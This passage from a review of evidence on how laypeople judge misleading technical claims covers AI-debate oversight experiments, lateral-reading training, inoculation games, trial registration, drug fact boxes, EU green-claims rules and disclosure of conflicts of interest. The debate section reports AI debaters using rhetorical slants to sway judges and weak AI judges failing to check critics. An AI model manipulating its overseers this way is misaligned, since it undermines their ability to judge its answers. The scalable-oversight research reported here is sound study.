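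Participants' own research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confirmation Bias*, the conference version of the paper, that when people found nothing to contradict the AI's answer, they often took this as support for it. This resembles selection neglect, since a search that begins from the AI's answer does not produce a fair sample of the evidence. Half of the participants also had a list of questions to investigate that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but the list made no overall difference. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts often thought that fewer than half of its six suggested questions would lead a novice towards the right answer.

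An earlier experiment by the same team was closer to a debate. Its 192 participants questioned an AI model about four problems, and half of them first read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. Overall accuracy was similar, at 73 per cent with the arguments and 69 per cent without. On the problems that the model got wrong, however, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The effect would matter most for people whose adviser is usually reliable, because an opposing argument gives them a reason to doubt the adviser on the few occasions when they should.

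### Debaters who present the same facts differently

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied something closer to misleading framing. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story. They could interpret the evidence freely but could not invent any. In most of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical device: returning to points from its opening to anchor the judge's view, speaking longer, using professional-sounding jargon, or using logical fallacies. The other side's speeches stayed the same. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit.

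The devices moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not its suspect was guilty. Each of the four seemed to help by 7 to 11 points, but there were too few judges per device to be sure of any one effect. The average probably overstates what such devices usually do, because Liu and colleagues kept a slanted debate only if the slant had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. The effect might have been larger, though, if the arguments had been tailored to each judge.

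After the verdict, the researchers asked participants which side had used a biased style, and only 30 per cent identified it. Those who did had chosen that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. Noticing the slant may have protected them, but people who had already voted against that side may also have been quicker to call it biased.

Judges also found the culprit more often when his accuser spoke first (63 per cent of the time) than when the accuser spoke second (41 per cent). The experiment used only four stories, and the true accuser always spoke first in the same two, so part of this gap may come from the stories. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who wrote about matters such as motive. This doesn't prove that attending to physical evidence made them more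 accurate, but it would be sensible to try teaching judges to do so.

### Critics whom the judge doesn't check

If an opponent helps by supplying a fact or an objection, she must know more than the judge, and the judge must use what she supplies. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied both requirements with AI models in every role. One model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. In the debates, a second copy of that model acted as a critic and decided for itself whether the answer was right. A weaker model then judged the answer. A program could check the solution to every problem, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

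| Debater and judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge did its own checking, no critic | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1 point | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0 points | 67% | 53% |

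The gain is measured on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally, and the checking rates cover only the cases in which the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic helped in the first three pairs, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. The paper on the same experiments, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), describes these judges as treating the critic's objection as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to verify. With just five pairs, the pattern is only suggestive.

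One of the successful debates concerned a program that had to arrange points into a branching tree so that their scores added up to a given total. Each point's score is the number of points in its own branch, itself included. The program had to refuse totals that no tree could reach, but it refused only those smaller than the number of points. The judge, working alone, checked the examples supplied with the problem, found that the program got them all right and accepted it. The critic pointed out that three points can't total less than five, because the top point scores three and the other two at least one each. The judge redid this sum, saw that the program would wrongly attempt a total of three, and rejected it.

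Without the critic, the judge had checked the answer carefully, but only within the framing it was given. The critic only had to supply one case that the answer's defender had not mentioned and that the judge could work out for itself, without being taught programming. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first message.

In one failed debate, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong result when its input was zero. The judge made a table to check this and wrongly wrote in it that the program had a special rule for zero. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

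Weak judges may do better when experts cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two AI experts work through their disagreement together step by step. With the collaborative format, the weakest judges did 6.3 percentage points better on average, while stronger judges did 3 or 4 points worse, presumably because they could learn from the debate itself. If novices resemble the weakest judges, a joint statement by the Danish bag researchers and their critics would help a shopper more than a televised debate between them. But if the experts shared an interest in leaving something out, they would leave it out of a joint statement too.

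Another research group dropped its project after two small pilots in which five people who couldn't program judged AI debates about what a piece of code would produce. On easy questions, the models argued so badly for the wrong answer that judges did well even with a single adviser. On harder ones, both sides made too many mistakes. The pilots therefore showed nothing about how novices fare against a skilled deceiver. The judges also checked little, opening less than one web page on average although each had a search engine beside the debate.

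### Disputes that no quotation settles

In all four of these experiments that tested both debate and a single adviser on human judges, the judges were nine or ten percentage points more accurate after a debate, but their accuracy ranged from 88 per cent in Khan's experiment to 58 per cent in Carro's. Khan's and Michael's judges could rely on quotations that a computer had matched to the story, Rahman's heard advisers cite reference sources, and Carro's had only the debaters' word. The experiments also differed in their subjects, debaters and judges, so the comparison is rough. But Carro and colleagues find a similar pattern in earlier research, where debate has helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and has had mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

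Verified quotations work well in these experiments because the answer to each question is in the story. In a dispute about framing, both sides' quotations would be verified. The Danish researchers printed 52 reuses and 7,100 reuses in the same table, and a debater could quote either figure. The judge would still have to decide how much weight to give ozone damage relative to climate change, and whether to count litter. She would also have to choose between two answers, when the fair one might be that a cotton bag does well on one kind of harm and badly on another.

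Some of the earlier cases would suit a debate better. An opponent at the fusion announcement could have mentioned the 300 MJ of electricity that the laser used. An opponent of Komen's advertisement would need a little longer to explain lead time, but a novice can follow a short example. Both objections are small enough for a judge to confirm without becoming an expert, like those that helped Elasky's better judges.

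Hann argued that newer data cut the cotton bag's ozone figure sixteenfold, and a novice can't check that without the industrial databases behind the study. She could follow an objection to his figure of 31 reuses if somebody raised it, though, because the mistake is simple arithmetic. A debate between Hann and the Danish researchers might therefore have corrected his mistake for her but left her unable to judge his best point.

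The experiments presented every judge with an opponent of the claim, gave both sides equal time and paid the judge to pay attention. Someone buying a battery, or a woman reading Komen's advertisement in a magazine, usually sees the claim without hearing from an opponent. Outside a courtroom or a laboratory, somebody first has to notice that a claim deserves an answer, and then reach the people who saw it.

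## Trials of training and habits for readers

When no opponent challenges an advocate's claim, readers have to check it themselves, and researchers have tried to teach them how. Most of the trials used false headlines or untrustworthy websites rather than true but misleading figures, so good results may not carry over to a claim like "charges in ten minutes". Few researchers tested participants again weeks later to see whether the training had lasted.

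### Lateral reading

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford first-year students judge live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Pediatricians, and could look up anything online. The Academy has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The College is a splinter group of a few hundred members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Both websites had a logo and a motto. The researchers gave two points for a correct and specific description of a site, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one.

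| Average score out of 2 | The Academy | The College |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Students | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Historians and students mostly stayed on each site and read down the page, weighing its logo, address and description of itself. Fact-checkers left almost at once and opened new tabs to see what others said about the organisation, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name. He read its Wikipedia entry, which linked to newspaper reports about the group, and returned to the article after 80 seconds.

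The scores reflect discernment, because someone who trusted both sites or distrusted both would have got one of them wrong. But fact-checkers judge sources for a living, so their success doesn't prove that other people can learn the skill in a few lessons.

In *Lateral reading* (2021), Breakstone, Smith and colleagues taught 87 students in an online nutrition course to check a website by leaving it and consulting other sources. Over four one-hour modules, the students watched videos about lateral reading, evaluated nutrition websites and then watched recordings of a researcher evaluating the same sites. Their average score on a test about social and political sources rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. One question showed them a website that disputes the scientific consensus on climate change and receives money from fossil fuel companies. Three of the 87 students left the site to check it before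 the course, and 67 did afterwards. But only 36 of those 67 found a good reason to question the site. The other 31 still trusted it or rejected it for irrelevant reasons.

Breakstone's team had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from taking a similar test twice. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) reports a study with matched controls. High school teachers in one city district gave six one-hour lessons over three months, and their students improved significantly more at judging online sources than students in ordinary classes. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues) reaches a similar conclusion about a Canadian curriculum that 2,278 students completed.

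Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, pooled 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to judge sources. Lessons in lateral reading improved results by 0.55 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical student above about 71 per cent of untrained students. The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from a small harm (−0.34) to a very large benefit (1.44). Across all the teaching methods, people's search behaviour improved by 0.51 standard deviations but their judgements of credibility by only 0.29. Breakstone's students showed the same gap, so it seems easier to teach people to search for information about a source than to use what they find well.

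Adults trained outside a classroom gained less. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* describes a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,666 Germans. One group learned to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and another learned to search for evidence about a specific claim. Both groups became slightly more discerning, though some of the gains were too small to rule out chance. Two weeks later all groups, including the controls, had improved, and the trained groups no longer had a detectable lead.

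Lateral reading helps readers find out who is behind a claim, but the source is often not the problem with a technical claim. A reader who looked up Susan G. Komen in 2011 would have found a large, well-known breast cancer charity, and might have trusted its comparison of survival rates more as a result. Fact-checkers also ask what the evidence is and what other sources say. Those questions could have led her to the criticism Woloshin and Schwartz published the following year, but only if she had looked up the statistic as well as the charity.

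### Searching for oneself

Searching online to check a false claim can make people more likely to believe it. In 2024 Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in *Nature* on five experiments in which people judged recent news articles. In the first, participants encouraged to search online were 19 per cent more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In another, participants rated an article, searched and then rated it again. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to "true". Only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called it true corrected their answer.

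The increase was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. Some had pasted in the article's headline, which tends to bring up other sites repeating the same story. Searching also raised belief in true articles from low-quality outlets, so part of the effect was simply greater trust. A shopper who searched for "cotton bag 7,100 times" would have the same problem, because the pages that match best are the ones that repeat the number without its footnote.

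Neil Levy argued in 2022 that when lay people "do their own research" on expert topics, they are more likely to destroy knowledge than to produce it. He thinks they may still investigate to understand a subject better, provided they expect to end up agreeing with the experts. Hardwig similarly argues that a patient should not read up on her illness and diagnose herself. Deferring to experts works well when their view has reached the reader intact. It doesn't help a reader who has received a true expert finding in a misleading form, because she can only find that out by going back to the original source.

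The Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, describes a kind of research that laypeople can do. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, rejected the drug AZT for pregnant women with HIV, citing a large scientific literature that called it dangerous. Such papers existed, but the sociologist Harry Collins points out that anyone able to search a medical database could have seen that they were mostly old and very rare among the papers on the drug. A searcher could learn this without judging whether any of the papers was right.

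Aslett's participants searched however they chose. The German participants who learned to search for evidence about a claim did not become worse at judging it, and they trusted reliable sources more. The difference suggests that the method of searching matters, though the trials also differed in country, articles and measures.

### Inoculation against manipulation

Psychologists try to "inoculate" people against manipulation by showing them a weakened example of a technique and explaining how it works, so that they will recognise it later. In 2019 Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden reported on *Bad News*, an online game in which players build a following by spreading fake news. Each level teaches a trick, such as impersonating an official account, stirring up emotion or inventing a conspiracy. About 15,000 people rated posts before and after playing, and they judged the fake ones less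 reliable afterwards.

In 2022 the same two researchers and their colleagues tested 90-second videos about tricks such as false dichotomies and scapegoating. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, viewers became better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The team then ran the videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked viewers one test question within a day. Viewers were about 5 per cent better at naming the technique than people who hadn't seen the advertisement.

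One earlier experiment came closer to testing misleading framing. In 2017 John Cook and colleagues used a petition against the scientific consensus on climate change, which about 31,000 Americans with science degrees had signed. The number sounds impressive because the organisers counted any science degree, but very few signatories had studied the climate. Some participants first read an explanation of how campaigns use unqualified experts, illustrated with tobacco advertising. The explanation neutralised the petition's effect on their opinions. Cook's team didn't show them a fair survey of climate scientists, so the explanation might have made them discount any list of experts.

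The main objection to the games is similarly that players may rate fake posts as less reliable only because they have grown warier of every post. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about covid, using the area under the ROC curve, which measures discernment separately from general suspicion. When the real and fake items were comparable, players were no better at telling them apart than before, but they were more likely to call any item false.

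The games' defenders have replied with new data. In 2024 Johannes Leder and colleagues reported that *Bad News* improved discernment when players also did exercises with feedback. In 2026 Almog Simchon and colleagues, including van der Linden, pooled inoculation experiments using signal detection theory and found that people's discernment improved. Both sides could be right, because the pooled result averages many kinds of inoculation, and a game without feedback could still mostly make players suspicious.

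Other findings on the videos are less encouraging. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2024 that teaching people about emotional manipulation improved discernment only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues studied how long inoculation lasts and found in 2021 that players of *Bad News* still rated fake news as less reliable three months later if the researchers had kept testing them in between. Without those tests, the effect faded within two months.

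### A playbook of persuasion

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to avoid both problems. Earlier teams had chosen which tricks to teach, but Guo's team identified them from 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined in 51 languages. With the help of a language model, they sorted the persuasion methods into 13 groups, such as appeals to fear, appeals to authority and conspiracy theories.

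They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five briefings. The full briefing covered the 13 groups, how common each was and which tended to appear together. It also included practice on three claims with feedback, and a reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't prove a claim false. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were, seven true and 13 false, on a scale from 1 to 7.

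| Effect of the full briefing, compared with no briefing | Change in the gap between ratings of true and false claims |
|---|---|
| All claims | +0.23 points (not significant) |
| Claims on unfamiliar topics | +0.42 points |
| Claims on familiar topics | +0.04 points |

The evidence supports the second half of the paper's title better than the first. Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 whichever briefing people received, so the playbook didn't make them cynical. Judgement clearly improved only for unfamiliar topics, and the gain there could have been as small as 0.03 points. The result was slightly better when measured by the area under the curve. With the full briefing, the chance that a person rated a true claim above a false one rose from 76 to 80 per cent, which was only just statistically significant.

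The experiment had several limitations. After the briefing, participants reported how familiar they were with each topic, and the briefing may have influenced their answers. Of the people who started a playbook briefing, 85 per cent finished the study, compared with 92 per cent of the others, so those who stayed may have been keener. An AI model wrote all the false claims, and participants took no follow-up test.

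The reminder seems to be important. The researchers also gave the playbook to language models, and without the reminder one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became more sceptical of true claims but not of false ones. With the reminder, it judged both more accurately. Similarly, a layperson who learned only to be wary of appeals to authority could wrongly distrust a real engineer. The playbook would also do little to alert her to a misleading battery advertisement that doesn't appeal to fear, conspiracy or authority.

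### Teaching fallacies by asking questions

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built a chatbot tutor that argues with a learner who believes a flawed argument. In their example, the learner thinks a candidate is unfit for office because the candidate's friend was involved in scandals. The tutor divides what the learner writes into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption that connects the two, then addresses one weakness in each reply. It may ask for evidence or question an assumption, for instance by asking for a case where the friend's behaviour harmed the candidate's work. It offers a rebuttal only when the learner has given a complete argument.

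Twenty people debated statements from American presidential debates with this tutor and with an ordinary chatbot. They rated the tutor's helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5 and the chatbot's at 3.35, but people can find a lesson helpful without learning much from it. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether participants could spot fallacies better afterwards, so there is no evidence yet on discernment, general suspicion or how long any benefit lasts.

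Separating evidence from assumptions would help readers detect misleading framing more than a list of named fallacies would. The evidence in the battery advertisement is sound, but the assumption that a driver on a long trip needs to charge only from 10 to 50 per cent is mistaken. The buyer makes that assumption herself, so she would have to question her own reasoning as well as the advertiser's.

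### Noticing one's own ignorance

People often think they understand how something works until they try to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, tested whether exposing this illusion would make people listen to experts. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Trade with China makes most Americans better off" on a five-point scale. They then saw the opinions of 100 people, described either as professional economists or as members of the public, and rated their agreement again.

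In the first study, which had no explanation task, participants moved about as far towards the public's opinion as towards the economists'. In the second, 399 people first had to write a step-by-step account of how trade with China affects the American economy. Afterwards they moved 0.33 points towards the economists' opinion and 0.11 towards the public's. Explaining how a city recycles its waste, or how a helicopter takes off, seemed to work just as well, which suggests that failing to explain something makes people more humble, whatever the topic.

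The fifth study added the proper control group that these studies lacked. Participants who copied out a passage of text instead of explaining anything moved 0.28 points towards economists, and those who tried to explain an economic issue moved 0.32, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explaining reappeared when Meyers and colleagues pooled all five studies, with 2,862 people, but much of that comparison is between studies run at different times. The effect disappeared again when they pooled only the last two.

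In the pooled averages, people who had written an explanation moved 0.30 points towards economists, compared with 0.20 for the controls. They moved 0.12 points towards the public, compared with 0.21 for the controls. About half of the effect therefore came from them paying less attention to people like themselves.

Meyers and colleagues measured how receptive people were to expert advice immediately after the task, not whether they could tell good advice from bad. After failing to explain how charging works, a battery buyer might trust the company's engineer more, which would make things worse. She would benefit if she went to an independent expert instead. Trying to explain the claim itself might help more directly. If she tried to write out how a ten-minute stop would get her to her destination, she might notice that she didn't know how full the battery would be.

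### Questions to put to a technical claim

A reader may remember a few questions more easily than a course. Suppose a company advertises a heat pump that "delivers four units of heat for every unit of electricity". Heat pumps can do this because they move heat indoors from the outside air instead of generating it. The company measured the figure with the outside air at 7°C and the water heated to 35°C, which suits underfloor heating. One buyer's radiators need water at 55°C, and in her house the pump would average 2.8 units over a winter.

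If electricity costs 27p a unit, gas costs 7p and her old boiler is 90 per cent efficient, a unit of heat from gas costs 7.8p. At the advertised efficiency, a unit of heat from the heat pump would cost 6.8p, a saving of 13 per cent. If the pump delivers 2.8 units of heat per unit of electricity, the cost would be 9.6p and her heating bill would rise by 24 per cent.

| Question | What the buyer could find out | Evidence that asking helps |
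|---|---|---|
| What did the figure leave out? | Cold days, and radiators that need hotter water | Partly tested. Enke's one-line reminder reduced selection neglect, but his participants knew what was missing |
| What other measures exist? | The average over a whole winter, or the cost of a unit of heat | Mostly reasoned advice. Asking BBC readers for the absolute risks seemed to make them notice that they didn't know them |
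| What would a well-informed opponent cite? | The price of electricity, which a boiler maker would gladly mention | Partly tested. Real opponents helped judges in debate experiments |
| What does the track record show? | Earlier customers' bills before and after installation | Reasoned advice, from Goldman among others |
| What do people with no stake in the sale say? | Measurements from homes like hers | Tested for judging websites, as Fendt and colleagues found, but not for technical figures |
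| What would change the expert's mind? | The kinds of house for which an installer would advise against the pump | Reasoned advice, which Time gives to journalists |

Some indirect evidence suggests that imagining an opponent's reply helps readers. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. People judged the studies more even-handedly when they asked themselves whether they would have accepted the same methods if the results had gone the other way. Telling people to be unbiased did not help. But the heat-pump buyer also needs to know enough to imagine what a boiler maker would say, and a newcomer may never have compared electricity and gas prices.

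Some questions are designed for journalists to ask experts in person. Several of those in Time come from Vanessa Schipani, a researcher who has also worked as a science journalist. She suggests asking why an expert favours one explanation over its rivals, what evidence would change the expert's mind, and whether anyone is looking for it. She also suggests asking about values, such as why a scientist gives more weight to stopping a virus than to the economic harm of a lockdown. Schipani thinks a scientist who can't answer these questions is at least partly untrustworthy until she does. The heat-pump company's engineer could answer them all honestly, so they work best on experts who haven't thought about what they left out.

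Time also urges journalists to tell readers whether an expert is reporting research or arguing for a cause, and which findings a claim rests on. He thinks journalists' greatest advantage is their access to several leading experts with different views, and that they should generally rely on it before doing their own research. Most readers have no such access, although the buyer can ask two installers and someone who already owns a heat pump. No trial supports any of this advice, and Time himself says there is no foolproof recipe for judging expertise.

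Every figure leaves something out, so readers who reject any claim that fails one of the questions will reject nearly everything. They would do better to ask whether each omission would change their decision. Suppose a rival company advertises "2.8 units of heat over a typical winter, with ordinary radiators". That figure leaves out the cost of installation and the noise of the fan, but neither would change what a buyer expects to pay for a unit of heat. Researchers could test the questions by giving readers both advertisements and checking whether they come to doubt the first company's claim but not the rival's.

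## Field evidence on reporting rules and disclosure

European law requires energy labels to grade most heat pumps at water temperatures of both 35°C and 55°C, so a buyer with old radiators can look up the grade that applies to her house without asking what temperature the manufacturer assumed. Rules like this change a claim before it reaches the novice, so they work even if she suspects nothing. Legislators, journals and standards bodies have tried to standardize what technical claims measure, how they are presented and what they include. They have also made advocates disclose what they stand to gain.

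### Choosing the outcome before seeing the results

A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure, days in hospital and dozens of other outcomes. Researchers who choose what to emphasise after seeing the results can report the most favourable ones. Trial registration guards against this. Before the first patient joins, the researchers enter the trial in a public register that records the date. They name a primary outcome, which is the main test of whether the treatment works, and any secondary outcomes. Anyone can later compare the published paper with this plan. The United States and many other countries require registration by law. Preregistration in psychology and economics is similar but usually voluntary.

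Researchers may change their plans after a trial begins, but under CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that hundreds of medical journals endorse, the paper must report every planned outcome and explain any such change.

Trial registration may have had a large effect on reported results. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, after registration had begun, two did. Other things changed around 2000, so the comparison can't prove that registration was the cause.

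Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether researchers and journals follow reporting rules. For all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, they compared the paper with the protocol or register entry from before the trial began. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each of those trials.

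| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Secondary outcomes reported correctly | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
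| All five | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The *BMJ*'s figure of 25 per cent means little because its three trials had only four primary outcomes in total. Across the five journals, researchers added 365 outcomes without telling readers they were new. A short declaration would have satisfied the guidelines. Goldacre and colleagues made one when they added two outcomes to their own study.

They didn't judge whether any of the changes misled readers, but a 2015 review of earlier research gives some idea. In the studies that looked at its effect, outcome switching favoured statistically significant results in about half of the trials.

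Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* defended the omissions by saying that they lacked space for every planned outcome, although the papers included several unplanned ones. *Annals* editors wrote that planned outcomes are sometimes poor choices, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This would be a fair objection to a rule that forbade changes, but CONSORT only requires researchers to declare them.

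Some replies showed that even expert editors can misread an outcome when they check it. Goldacre's team had complained that a hepatitis trial omitted a planned measurement four weeks after treatment ended. The *New England Journal of Medicine* answered that the figure was in the paper, but the figure it cited was from the fourth week of treatment.

Psychologists don't follow their preregistered plans closely either. In 2021 Aline Claesen and colleagues examined 27 studies that *Psychological Science* had published with a preregistration badge. Only two followed their plans exactly, and nine of the others disclosed none of their departures. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues later compared several hundred preregistered psychology studies with the resulting articles. About half the studies left out a planned hypothesis, and 57 per cent added a new one. But the added hypotheses were not clearly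 more likely to be statistically significant, so many of these changes may have been carelessness rather than cherry-picking. Readers therefore learn little from the word "preregistered", to which the laypeople in Wiechert's experiment gave no weight, unless somebody has compared the article with the plan.

### Drug fact boxes

Registration commits researchers in advance to what they will measure, but an advertiser can still present the result in a flattering way. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, who criticised Komen's advertisement, designed a "drug facts box" to replace the small print in American drug advertisements. It is a one-page table showing how many people benefited and how many suffered side effects, with and without the drug.

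They published two randomised trials of the box in 2009. In one, participants saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, called Maxtor and Amcid. Some also saw fact boxes, while the control group saw the standard list of risks and side effects. Maxtor was much better than Amcid. According to Dartmouth Medicine, 70 per cent of people with the boxes recognised that it was "a lot more effective", compared with 8 per cent of the control group. When the researchers asked participants which drug they would take for bothersome heartburn, 68 per cent of people with the boxes chose Maxtor, compared with 31 per cent of the control group.

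The second trial used drugs that prevent heart attacks. Among participants given the box, 72 per cent correctly identified how much a statin reduced the risk, compared with 9 per cent of the control group. Most of the control group overestimated the benefit, many by a factor of ten or more.

These differences are far larger than those in most trials of training for readers. They also reflect discernment, because a box that only made people suspicious would not have helped them pick the better heartburn drug. But participants chose between drugs on paper, and the trials didn't test whether they would ask their own doctors for different prescriptions.

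The box's contents depend on who fills it in. When staff at the FDA, the American drug regulator, tried making sample boxes, they liked the idea but found it hard to produce accurate ones for drugs with several uses or many trials. Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows how much the choice of evidence can matter. Only one of its two main trials favoured the drug. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a 2026 review that Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces a box that combines both trials. It shows no meaningful difference from a placebo on memory, reasoning or functioning, and gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding. An advertiser could fill in the same table with true numbers from the favourable trial alone.

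### What an environmental claim covers

The international standard for life cycle assessment, ISO 14044, has special requirements for public claims that a product is environmentally as good as or better than a competing one. The organisation that commissions the study must have it reviewed by a panel of at least three people, chaired by an independent expert. The researchers must compare products that do the same job, one type of harm at a time. They may not combine the harms into a single score, because the weight given to each is a value judgement.

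These requirements address several of the problems in the shopping-bag case, but they apply only to the study itself, so a newspaper can still put the worst of fifteen indicators in a headline. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, and under its terms a critical review is not an endorsement of the claim. The sponsor normally chooses the chair, who then chooses the other reviewers.

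The European Union has gone further with Directive 2024/825, which amends two older consumer laws, according to the law firm TLT's *The EU's empowering consumers for the Green Transition Directive*. It bans companies from making an environmental claim about a whole product when the claim is true only of part of it. The directive's example is a product advertised as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled. The ban is on a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the claim misled anyone. Cooley's *Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive* (2026) explains that companies now need third-party verification for claims about their future environmental performance.

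The ban covers one kind of boundary choice very well, but it applies only to environmental claims that businesses make to consumers. It would not cover "charges in ten minutes" or an advertisement for cancer screening. Google's water figure, which includes only water that evaporates at data centres, would be a harder case because the company published it in a technical paper, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as advertising.

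The rules have applied since 27 September 2026. Governments had until 27 March to write them into national law, but many were late. Linklaters' *The Directive on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition* reports that the European Commission began infringement procedures on 28 May. The Commission sent formal notices to 20 of the 27 member states, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Pushes for Transposition of the EmpCo Directive on Environmental Claims*. A directive binds companies only through national law, so the delay matters to shoppers in those countries. By early December the rules had applied for only ten weeks, which is too short to show whether they have changed what shoppers believe.

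### Telling the listener about a conflict of interest

Many regulators and professional bodies let advocates say what they like if they disclose their interests. In theory, listeners then discount the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can do the opposite of what regulators intend.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes an experiment that split 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a distance, then used an adviser's written suggestion to guess its value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told some estimators about this conflict of interest,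 in large bold type directly below the advice. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results.

| Average, for jars worth $18.16 on average | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
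| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, but estimators increased their discount by only about $2.50. Their guesses became less accurate and their pay fell, though the drop in pay was just short of statistical significance.

Most people undervalued the jars, so the exaggerated advice happened to push the average guess almost exactly to the right answer. Estimators who knew about the conflict still made larger errors, because their guesses varied so much. To keep exaggerated advice from correcting people's guesses again, Cain and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the prices of four real houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000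 and those who disclosed it $255,000. This time disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly more, but they still earned less than when they didn't know about the conflict.

Sunita Sah repeated the house experiment in 2019. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest. As in the original study, there was little or no evidence that disclosure changed estimators' guesses, but in the two studies combined, disclosure left estimators financially worse off. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the effect on estimators.

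Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after a disclosure. Advisers may expect the listener to discount the advice and inflate it to compensate, or they may feel that it is acceptable to mislead a listener who has been warned. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report stronger evidence for the second reason. People judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came before it. Evidence for the first was mixed, since some advisers toned down their advice for fear that the listener would dismiss it.

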